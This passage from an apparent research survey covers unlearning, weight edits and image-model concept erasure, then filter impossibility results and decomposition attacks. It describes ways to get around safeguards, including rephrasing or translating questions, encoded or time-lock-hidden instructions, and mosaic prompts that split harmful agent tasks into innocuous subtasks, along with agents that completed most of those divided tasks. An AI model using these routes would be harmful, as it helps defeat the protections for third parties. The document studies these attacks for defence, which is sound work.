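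The evidence about wording within English is weaker. Skow and colleagues report that after unlearning, the right answer was most accessible when questions were rephrased with verbs such as "could" or "might". But the right answers to these questions also had the highest probabilities before unlearning, and by a wider margin than afterward, so the questions may be easier to answer rather than harder to unlearn.

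### Where the facts were learned

When Skow and colleagues compared methods, they unlearned facts in the language in which the model had learned them. A developer often won't know which language that was. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the learning and unlearning languages separately, again with invented authors. They scored answers with a program that checks whether an answer means the same as the correct one. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after unlearning with DPO, when tested in the language in which it had learned the facts.

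| Facts learned in | Before unlearning | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 | 86 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 87 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 | 89 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in the original language worked almost completely in all five cases. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, but little of what it had learned in Russian and nothing in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that both a shared script and a shared language family help. The effect of script is easier to see here, because unlearning in English removed far more in Turkish, which shares its script but is unrelated to it, than in Russian, which is distantly related but uses a different script.

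After learning the facts in Turkish, the model scored only 11 on English questions, yet unlearning those questions cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve the facts when asked in English but has trouble expressing them in English. They tested this before any unlearning by telling the model which language to answer in. With facts learned in English, the model scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German, and 61 points higher when it answered in English.

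If a test translates both the question and the answer, a low score may only show that the model is bad at producing the fact in that language. A user can get around this by asking for the answer in another language.

The facts also seem to survive in the unlearned models. Xiang and colleagues unlearned facts about a separate group of authors and recorded how the activations changed. They then subtracted this change from the original unlearned model's activations while it answered questions about the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, without further training. The researchers chose how strongly to apply the subtraction using these same questions, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider would achieve. The method also needs access to the activations, which users of a commercial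 chatbot don't have. Still, the recovery suggests that DPO mostly changed how the models answered rather than what they had stored.

### From small models to larger ones

These results come from open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the SUITE experiment with direct questions only used one 3-billion-parameter model and one topic. They still show that success on the trained form of a question doesn't establish that the fact was removed, because one clear failure is a counterexample whatever the model's size. The lesson about test design applies to larger models too, since a developer can't know in advance which phrasings a method will miss.

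The rates may be higher or lower in larger, more capable models. A larger model may represent a fact in a way that depends less on its wording or language, so unlearning one form would affect more of the others. But a more capable model can work out more from a vague description, which gives users more ways to reach a fact that the training missed.

The available comparisons don't settle this even for small models. GradDiff training on SUITE's fuller set of questions left Llama-3.2-3B with 38% of the facts it was meant to forget and Qwen3.5-9B with 61%. NPO left Llama with 29% and Qwen with 5%, but it also cut Qwen's accuracy on the facts to keep from 52% to 30%. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain either difference.

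How a model learned its facts may matter as much as its size. In the language studies, each model learned invented facts through brief fine-tuning, often in a single language. A large commercial model's training data will have mentioned the Challenger disaster thousands of times, in many languages and kinds of text. Knowledge from such varied sources may be less tied to one language, so the Hindi example could exaggerate how easily a well-known fact survives a change of script. ORT and SUITE avoid this problem by using facts the models learned in their original training, and they still found large differences between kinds of question.

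## Weight edits and image-model erasure that target a name

The unlearning methods tested with ORT and SUITE trained models on questions or passages about the target. A weight edit can start from the target's name alone, because it changes what the model retrieves after reading that name. The edit therefore depends less on the format of a question, but it may do little when a user describes the target without naming it. Researchers have tested such descriptions more directly in image generators, where erasure methods also often start from a name.

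### How a rank-one edit works

A weight edit changes a matrix $W$ that works as a lookup table. The matrix maps a key $k$ to a value $v$, which the layer adds to the activation. By the last token of a person's name, the early layers have gathered information about who the person is, and the values add facts such as the person's profession.

Ye and colleagues call their weight edit ROCR (rank-one concept redirection). Their main example makes the model mistake Stephen King for Donald Trump. The program runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the keys at the last token of the name. This average is $k_f$, and the value it produces is $v_f$. The program also averages the activations after the layer, which gives $h_f$ for King and, from sentences containing Trump's name, $h_t$. It then sets a new value for King's key:

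$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

Because the layer adds the value to the activation, this turns King's activation into Trump's.

The program then has to change $W$ so that $k_f$ produces $v_r$ while other keys keep their values. ROCR's formula for the change simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_r-v_f)\,k_f^\top P}{1+k_f^\top P k_f}$$

The matrix $P$ strips from a key every component that also occurs in the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, so most text should produce the same values as before. For any key $k$, the edit shifts the value by $m(k)(v_r-v_f)$, where

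$$m(k) = \frac{k_f^\top P k}{1+k_f^\top P k_f}$$

Every shift points in the same direction, hence the term "rank-one", and only its size depends on the key. Suppose, for illustration, that $k_f^\top P k_f$ is 9. King's own key then gets 90% of the intended shift, a key for which $k_f^\top P k$ is 1 gets 10%, and a key with no overlap gets none.

The formula suggests why an edit built from a person's name may fail when a prompt describes the person instead. The question "Who wrote *Carrie*?" contains the title of King's first novel but not his name. If the key at "Carrie" overlaps little with $k_f$, the model retrieves the author as before. The edit may also come too early in the network. ROCR edits layers 4 to 6, and a model might not identify the person described until later layers.

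### What ROCR's tests cover

The table shows how far ROCR lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 100 famous people.

| Format | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.5% | 3.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 59.6% | 7.8% |
| Multiple choice | 24.5% | 3.1% |
| Spelled-out answer | 28.7% | 1.8% |

ROCR lowered the probability of the target facts more than gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning or DPO did in every format. It also did the least damage to other facts in every format except multiple choice. One ROCR edit took 21 seconds, whereas DPO took up to 40 minutes. ROCR's effect on multiple choice was still weak. After allowing for guesses among four options, it achieved about 38% of the largest possible fall, only slightly more than gradient ascent. ROCR's lead was less clear on Mistral-7B, where NPO removed more of the target facts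 in the fill-in-the-blank format but did far more damage to other facts.

These results show that the edit survives many changes to the text around a name, but not what happens without the name. Every test question printed in the paper contains at least the person's surname, including those meant to be adversarial. One of these mentions "King's stories" and then asks where he was born. "Who wrote *Carrie*?" would better test the edit when a person is described but not named.

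After the redirection, the edited model no longer revealed the facts about King, but it made false statements about him. Asked for his first published novel, it answered *The Art of the Deal*. It also answered that his family had settled in Queens when he was 11, and it gave his father's first name as Fred. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to random noise, or to a vector that makes the model refuse. Both worked about as well as the original redirection, although the refusal version varied more between formats. A developer who wants to protect someone's privacy would probably prefer a refusal to a false biography.

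### Facts that depend on an edited fact

Earlier research on knowledge editing found a related problem. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for ripple effects, the other facts that should change when one fact is edited. If an edit gives a country a new president, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the president. The benchmark also includes questions that refer to the edited subject by other names. The editing methods of the time often failed to make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

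MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, uses questions that require a model to chain several facts. Edited models usually gave the new fact when asked for it directly but did very badly on the chained questions. The models tested on both benchmarks are now several years old, so the results are better evidence that this kind of failure exists than of how common it is today.

When the aim is to remove a fact, the same failure leaves the model with other facts that reveal it. A developer might remove King's year of birth, 1947, while the model can still work out how old he was when *Carrie* came out in 1974. From the answer, 26, a user could infer his birth year to within about a year. ROCR should be less prone to this when the question names King, because it replaces the whole person instead of one fact about him.

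### Training an image model away from a prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture and removes some of it. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, which influence the prediction. The image studies in this section mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced an erasure method, ESD, that needs only a short phrase $c$, such as an artist's name. They keep a frozen copy of the model, with weights $\theta^*$, and train the weights $\theta$ so that

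$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \approx \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is a partly finished image at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The bracket is how much the phrase changes the frozen copy's prediction, and the trained model learns to shift its prediction the opposite way, scaled by $\eta$. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.5 at some point in the image with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The phrase adds 0.3, so with $\eta=1$ the trained model should predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The model generates its own partly finished images for training, so the developer doesn't have to collect any.

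The same phrase can have a narrow or a broad effect, depending on which weights the training changes. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to the image. Training only these layers removed Van Gogh's style mainly from images whose prompts named him. Training the other layers instead removed parts of his style more widely, including from images in the style of other artists.

A broad effect is useful if prompts often imply the target without mentioning it. To remove nudity, the researchers therefore trained the other layers. On 4,703 test prompts, many of which did not mention nudity, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained on filtered images, produced 417. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 strengthened the erasure, increasing the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on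 ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

Erasing a target by name may remove only a typical feature of it, even with a broad method. Erasing "church" tended to remove crosses but leave the buildings. The share of images in which a classifier recognized a church fell only from 74% to 54%, while the average for the ten kinds of object tested fell from 78% to 13%.

The researchers also tested whether erasing a description affects the name. They trained a separate model to erase each of five phrases for the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", changing only the cross-attention layers. They then requested 100 images with prompts that named the tower. The original model drew it in 79 of them, and the erased models in 38 on average. The erasure generalized beyond the exact words, but the models still drew the tower about half as often as the original did. Gandikota and colleagues report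 similar results when they erased the name and tested the descriptions, but they give no figures. They also don't report whether the models could still draw other landmarks in Paris, which erasing a phrase as broad as "a famous landmark of Paris" might well have affected.

### Described styles and similar artists

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compare names and descriptions on a larger scale. For each of the 15 artists in their benchmark, EraseBench, they tested prompts that named the artist, described the style without the name, or named similar artists. For Van Gogh, a description mentioned Post-Impressionism, swirling brushstrokes and vibrant colors, and the similar artists were Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard. The table shows how often CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognized the requested style.

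| Erasure method | Erased artist, named | Erased artist, described | Similar artist, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |

UCE computes its new weights directly, much as ROCR does, while Receler and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. All five methods worked much better on the name than on the description. ESD reduced recognition by 79% for the name but by only 23% for the description. It also reduced recognition by 42% for similar artists such as Cézanne, so it affected them more than it affected descriptions of the target style that left out the name. Receler and AdvUnlearn also affected similar artists more than those descriptions.

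A description of a style identifies an artist less exactly than "the disaster of January 1986" identified Challenger. Many painters have used swirling brushstrokes and vibrant colors, and a developer who wants to stop imitations of Van Gogh may be happy for the model to paint Post-Impressionist sunflowers. Some of the 61.9% may therefore be acceptable. The damage to similar artists is harder to excuse, because those prompts named other artists.

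Erasure carried over better to descriptions of objects. One test described an emerald as a deep green, lustrous gemstone, without naming it. For a small group of objects described this way, recognition fell from 92.8% to 20.4% with Receler, 28.2% with MACE and 30.1% with AdvUnlearn. However, Receler also cut recognition of similar objects from 92.1% to 36.7%.

Results could vary widely between individual concepts. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", CLIP recognized 19% of the images for "cat" and 19% for "tabby", but 87% for "kitten". Receler reduced "kitten" to 2%, but also reduced "tiger" from 100% to 27%. Neither method affected images of houses or hot-air balloons, so testing only unrelated objects would not have detected the damage to tigers.

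Amara and colleagues also tried to protect similar animals by adding them to the retain set. This improved the images of those animals, though they remained worse than before erasure. But as the researchers added more similar animals, cats gradually reappeared. The evidence for this is sample images rather than measured rates, so it is weaker than the evidence in the table.

### Prompts that only imply the target

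*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) uses even less explicit test prompts. A language model wrote prompts that suggest a target without naming it, and the researchers generally kept those that made the original image model draw the target. One prompt, "A painting of starry night," still produced an image in Van Gogh's style after a method called SPM was used to erase that style.

The researchers tested 11 erasure methods on 18 targets. For each implied prompt, they compared the images generated before and after erasure, and gave a score of zero if the target still appeared. Otherwise, the score was the similarity of the two images, since the rest of the picture should stay the same. The average score across the 11 methods was 0.29 for artistic styles, 0.45 for objects, 0.58 for copyrighted characters and logos, and 0.60 for celebrities. A changed background also lowers the score,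 so these averages are not the share of prompts that the methods blocked.

Styles were probably the easiest targets to recover because a prompt can suggest a style with a famous subject or a few visual details. The higher scores for people and characters may partly reflect a limitation of the original model. If Stable Diffusion rarely draws the right person from a description, an erasure method has little to remove.

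### Synonyms and the choice of a replacement

An erasure method must also specify what the model should draw instead of the target. Many methods use an empty prompt or a general phrase such as "a photo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this choice affects other concepts. Erasing "English springer", a breed of dog, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but mostly preserved its ability to draw vehicles and buildings. The main exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model had also drawn poorly.

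Replacing the target with a close neighbor caused less damage than replacing it with an empty prompt. For example, the model could draw a clumber spaniel, another breed, when a user asked for an English springer. A synonym caused even less damage but hardly removed the target. Bui and colleagues therefore built AGE, a method that searches during training for a replacement related to the target but not synonymous with it.

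One test compared AGE with four other methods on ten kinds of object, erasing five at a time. The edited models were then prompted for the erased objects by name and by synonym, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". An object counted as recognized if it was among a classifier's top five guesses.

| Erasure method | Erased objects, by name | Erased objects, by synonym | Other objects, by name |
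|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 92.5% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.8% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 18.4% | 56.1% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.3% | 72.8% |
| CA | 3.2% | 32.6% | 66.5% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 37.7% | 95.6% |

AGE was by far the best at keeping the other objects and the worst at removing synonyms. It removed the named objects about as well as MACE and CA did, so it would have seemed to solve most of the problem if the researchers had tested only those names. UCE removed nearly everything the researchers wanted to remove, but also about half of what they wanted to keep.

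AGE's synonym score may be high partly because the classifier gets five guesses, which may include "English springer" for an image of a clumber spaniel. But even when only the first guess counted, the classifier recognized the erased objects 21.2% of the time for synonyms and 1.9% for names. Replacing the target with a similar concept probably changes the model less, which protects other objects but also leaves more ways to generate the target.

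### Listing other expressions for the target

One possible remedy is to train on other expressions for the target as well as its name. A program could look for these by choosing phrases that the text encoder represents similarly, but this similarity doesn't always match similarity in meaning. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) reports a distance from "dog" of 0.42 for "cat" and 0.47 for "pig", but 0.54 for "guide dog". An erasure that spread evenly outward from "dog" would affect cats and pigs before it reached guide dogs. This could help explain why some methods damage similar concepts while leaving other expressions for the target intact.

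CRCE instead asks a language model for two lists. The first contains expressions that refer to the target, such as "Disney's iconic mascot" for Mickey Mouse. The second contains neighbors to keep, such as Bugs Bunny. The language model also rates how certain it is about each entry, from "Very High" to "Very Low", and the program turns these ratings into weights from 1.0 to 0.2. The training loss adds two terms to the ESD loss:

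$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'}C_{c'}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon^{\text{anchor}}(c)\right\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_r C_r\left\|\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\right\|^2$$

The first new term pushes the prediction for each expression $c'$ towards $\epsilon^{\text{anchor}}(c)$, the prediction that ESD uses to erase the name $c$. The second keeps the prediction for each neighbor $r$ the same as in the frozen copy. The symbols $C_{c'}$ and $C_r$ are the certainty weights. At each step, the program draws five expressions and three neighbors at random from the lists.

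The data set has 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Each has 15 expressions and 15 neighbors. The researchers used ten of each for training and five of each for testing. The table shows how often a vision-language model (which can answer questions about images) recognized what the prompt asked for. The last two columns use only the test expressions and neighbors.

| Targets and method | Target's name | New expressions for it | New neighbors |
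|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, no erasure | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Objects, ESD | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| Objects, CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |
| Characters, no erasure | 88.3% | 30.1% | 86.8% |
| Characters, ESD | 3.3% | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Characters, CRCE | 0.0% | 7.5% | 80.3% |
| Celebrities, no erasure | 90.9% | 17.9% | 93.2% |
| Celebrities, ESD | 1.8% | 10.8% | 68.4% |
| Celebrities, CRCE | 1.8% | 1.3% | 87.0% |

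CRCE's most consistent advantage over ESD is preserving neighbors. It also removed more of the new expressions for objects and celebrities, but made almost no difference for characters. MACE reduced the new object expressions further, to 9.1%, but kept only 68.8% of the new neighbors.

For objects, CRCE generalized only partly from the listed expressions to new ones. The model still drew the target for 12.8% of the expressions used in training and 26.3% of the new ones. The paper's text gives 12.8% as the headline result, which overstates how well the method worked on new expressions. Drawing expressions at random during training helped, since a version trained with a fixed list still drew the target for 32.2% of the new ones. Many of the expressions were names for particular kinds of the object, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat", so the object results are weaker evidence about descriptions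 than about narrower names.

The results for people and characters involve more descriptions, but the original model often failed to interpret them correctly. It drew the right celebrity for only 17.9% of the new expressions, so CRCE's 1.3% is less impressive than the same figure would be for names. Fuchi and Takagi cite earlier work showing that larger text encoders help image models follow prompts more accurately. A newer generator with a better encoder might interpret many more of these descriptions correctly, which would give an erasure method more to remove and users more ways around it.

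## Requests whose parts are each permitted

A compositional request requires combining several facts or answers to get the target, unlike a phrase such as "Disney's iconic mascot", which refers to the target without naming it. If the model combines them within one answer, it needs the target fact as an intermediate step, so unlearning that fact should in principle prevent the answer. If the user combines answers from separate requests, the model may never use anything that a developer tried to remove.

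### One question that needs several facts

Qian and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether a model can still use an unlearned fact when a question requires reasoning. The facts come from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels, and the questions take six logical forms. The researchers illustrate the forms with the fact "The apple is red," and the questions in the table are invented examples based on it.

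| Form | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Connect one fact to another | What should drivers do at a traffic light the color of the apple? |
| Rule (modus ponens) | Apply a general rule to a case | If red fruit goes in the left basket, where does the apple go? |
| Alias (Leibniz's law) | Recognize another name for the same thing | The apple is the only fruit on the table. What color is the fruit on the table? |
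| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | Find what two things have in common | What color are both the apple and a fire engine? |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | Rule out the alternatives | The apple is red or green, and it isn't green. What color is it? |
| Reversal (modus tollens) | Reason back from something false | The object in the box isn't red. Could it be the apple? |

GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's questions from matched facts, with instructions not to state the fact the model was supposed to forget. Another language model then checked that each question could be split back into the original facts.

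To compare forms of different difficulty, the researchers measure forget quality:

$$\text{FQ} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

Forget quality is the drop in accuracy after unlearning divided by the accuracy before it, so a fall from 60% to 15% gives 75%. A negative score means accuracy rose. The division is needed because the models were less accurate on multi-step questions even before unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, then answered 82.9% of direct questions correctly but only 65.8% of multi-step ones.

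The table shows forget quality, in percent, for five of the six methods on that model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Attention shifting reduces the influence of key words in forget-set text.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Alias | Shared property | Elimination | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
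| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Most earlier multi-step benchmarks used only chains. By that test, the task-vector method did slightly better on multi-step questions (63.5) than on direct ones (59.0), but it scored only 27.6 on reversals. RMU, by contrast, suppressed alias questions much more than direct ones, the opposite of its result in the SUITE experiment.

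Multi-step questions are therefore not always harder to suppress. In the paper's results across all six methods and three models, the multi-step form had lower forget quality than direct questions in 62 of 108 comparisons. But in 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, at least one multi-step form scored lower than direct questions, often by more than 20 points, so a user who can try several forms can usually find one that is suppressed less well.

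Some of the low scores may come from the wording of the questions. One Harry Potter question asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and "Entity X" won't. A reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can work out that Entity X isn't his student. Another asks what Harry Potter is responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker, which states that he is one. A correct answer to such a question doesn't show that the model retained the fact it was meant to unlearn. This could also help explain how attention shifting raised accuracy on rule questions. Testing a reference model that never learned the facts would show how many questions can be answered without them.

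Blocking a deduction can also require removing more than the target fact. Qian and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, Eval-DU, which counts a fact as removed only if the model can't deduce it from the facts that remain. For the astronaut Judith Resnik, a developer would have to remove either the date of Challenger's last flight or the date of her death, though both are ordinary facts with other uses.

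### Why no filter can judge every text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters have limits even when a task isn't split across several requests. They support this with two mathematical results about judging a text by its meaning.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to requests and answers that contain computer programs. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain property in their behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

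For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will print the ending of a detective novel. If one could, someone could take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q silently and prints the ending if Q finishes. Checking the new program would then show whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A filter could reject any program it can't verify, or the developer could limit how long programs run, though either approach would stop some harmless programs. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice, but antivirus software can be useful even though it is imperfect.

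The other result covers texts of limited length, so limited memory doesn't weaken it. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts up to length $n$, and let $P$ be the texts that a filter permits. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user specifies. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the user knows how to decode it. If the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, then

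$$P=\emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n$$

so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

To see why, suppose that "Good morning" is permitted and "73 seconds" is forbidden. A code can swap these two texts and leave all others unchanged. The model may have used that code and the user may know it, so "Good morning" could mean "73 seconds". By the second assumption, "Good morning" would then be forbidden, but we supposed it was permitted. The same argument works for any other permitted text.

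The second assumption is very demanding, because it forbids any text from which the user could possibly decode something forbidden. A developer might reasonably accept a small risk that "Good morning" is a secret message. The swap in the example also wouldn't teach anyone anything, since a user who can specify it already knows about the 73 seconds. Someone who doesn't know the answer needs a code that works on any text, and the output of simple codes often looks strange enough for a filter to block.

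The assumption that a model can apply any code was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes encoding text. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools to change this, and current agents can run a program to do the encoding. But the proof covers only filters that check the output alone. A filter that also reads the request may find the instruction to use a code, and the paper doesn't cover monitors that examine a model's activations.

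Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, extended the argument to filters on requests. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. A user hides an instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a filter that runs for much less time does not. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the filter can't distinguish this request from an innocent one.

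The researchers prove that some language model has this weakness by constructing one. They call its behavior contrived, and the proof doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would solve a hidden puzzle and obey what it found. But they point out that cryptographers have seen weaknesses that seemed artificial become real attacks. The proof does identify a general problem for developers who want a filter that uses less compute than the model it protects, because the model can do computations that the filter can't.

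### Answers that are harmless on their own

A code hides a forbidden answer inside a single text. Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompts, which split the forbidden answer across several answers that can each be harmless even when fully understood. They note that Isaac Asimov used this idea in fiction, where several robots together poison a person through acts that each seem innocent.

This works against any filter that checks each request separately, whether by meaning or against a list of words. In principle, even a model with only two permitted outputs, such as "yes" and "no", can convey any message over enough requests. However, the user has to know what to ask and how the parts fit together. A model that outputs the letters of the alphabet hasn't revealed the novels someone could write with them. In the Resnik case, the user has to know that two matching dates would be significant.

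A better criterion would therefore measure what the user learns from all the answers together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose one for forbidden questions. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a user gives to the correct answer beforehand, and $p_1$ the probability after the interaction. The leakage is

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that Resnik died on Challenger's last flight, and the two dates raise this to 90%. The leakage is $0.9\times\ln 9$, about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the user still doesn't believe the answer.

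The researchers used this measure on biosecurity questions, with a guard model checking every request and answer. When a helper model split each question into harmless-looking ones, average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak method. Splitting also triggered the guard less often, at 0.34 times per attempt against 1.15. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage with the same helper (0.48 against 0.32) could be due to chance.

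As a safety guarantee, they propose a limit $\varepsilon$ on the expected leakage over any $k$ requests. The limit must hold for the most revealing set of requests and for every starting belief that the developer considers possible. Checking every set of requests is impractical, so they derive a bound from a limit $\varepsilon_1$ on each single request:

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I_j$$

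Here $I_j$ measures how much the $j$th reply depends on the earlier ones, given the user's starting beliefs about the forbidden question. If the replies are independent in this sense, the extra terms are zero and the limits add up. The Resnik dates are not independent, because they have to match if she died on the flight. The extra term accounts for the match, but someone would have to calculate it for every relevant combination of requests.

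### The cost to honest users

The paper also describes a simple way to limit the leakage from each request to $\varepsilon_1$. The user gets the model's answer with probability $t$, and otherwise an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak $L$ on average, then $t$ is $\varepsilon_1/L$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Suppose $L$ is 2 and the developer allows a total leakage of 1 over ten requests. Ignoring the extra terms, each request may leak 0.1, so $t$ is 5% and an honest user would get an answer to one question in 20.

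A developer could apply this only to sensitive questions, but would then need a classifier to recognize them, and neither question about Resnik looks sensitive. The researchers also prove that under any method meeting their criterion, an honest user who wants to know something close to the forbidden answer can learn little more than $\varepsilon$, unless the reply supports some permitted conclusion instead. The loss is therefore greatest for people with legitimate questions about the same subject.

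The criterion is close to a capability specification, since it limits what a user can learn no matter how they ask. But to calculate the leakage, the developer has to list the forbidden questions and answers, estimate what users already believe, and limit how many requests a person can make. Anyone who can open a new account can get around the limit on requests. The proposal is more useful as a definition of success and a way to score tests than as a filter that a company could install today.

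### Agents that receive a task in parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how current agents respond to harmful tasks that are divided into subtasks. Its benchmark, DECOMPBENCH, contains 253 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as databases and file storage. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, an average of six per task, and worded them to look like routine work.

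Three guard models then judged each subtask without seeing the rest of its task. They labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. A person checked 150 of these labels and agreed with at least 94.7% of them for each guard. The share of complete tasks that get past a guard may be smaller, because the guard could flag any of a task's parts. If errors were independent, a guard that flags 3% of subtasks would flag at least one part of about 17% of six-part tasks.

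The researchers gave agents each task either whole or one subtask at a time. For divided tasks, they cleared the conversation after every subtask but kept files and database changes, so later subtasks could build on earlier ones. In the table, a divided task counts as refused if the agent refused any part, and as completed only if the result passed every check.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused when divided | Completed whole | Completed when divided |
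|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed divided tasks less often than the older or smaller agents, partly because they refused parts of them more often. Refusals accounted for about a quarter of Opus 5's failures and a third of GPT-5.6-sol's. The rest were mistakes in carrying out the work, many of which the researchers attribute to overthinking, so the lower completion rates are not mainly a sign of greater safety.

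The low refusal rates don't necessarily show poor judgment about individual requests. If a subtask is harmless, an agent that refuses it is over-refusing. But the agent had to judge each part without the others. A person with no access to a capable model would have gained little by dividing these tasks, because a small model with its refusals removed attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none.

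More capable models may also give more useful answers to the separate parts of a harmful request. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested this with 600 harmful goals. They split each goal into questions and combined the answers in the same way each time, changing only the model that answered. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, a panel of language models generally rated the combined answers from larger models as more useful. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers still got the highest average score. Its partial refusals often contained useful information.

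The paper supports this with a theorem. Let $R$ be the chance that a model's answers to $k$ questions combine into something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same chance for an ideal model that matches the distribution of its training data. If $\Delta$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' answers, then

$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

As training reduces $\Delta$, the model's risk must approach the risk already in the data. But the bound is weak for answers of realistic length, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. With five questions, the bound reaches 1 when $\Delta$ is 0.4, and it then rules nothing out because both chances lie between 0 and 1. A 40-token answer reaches that value of $\Delta$ with an average divergence of only 0.01 per token.

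### Looking for related requests

A monitor that can see several requests together has more evidence to judge them by. In an operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers targeted thirty organizations by giving Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

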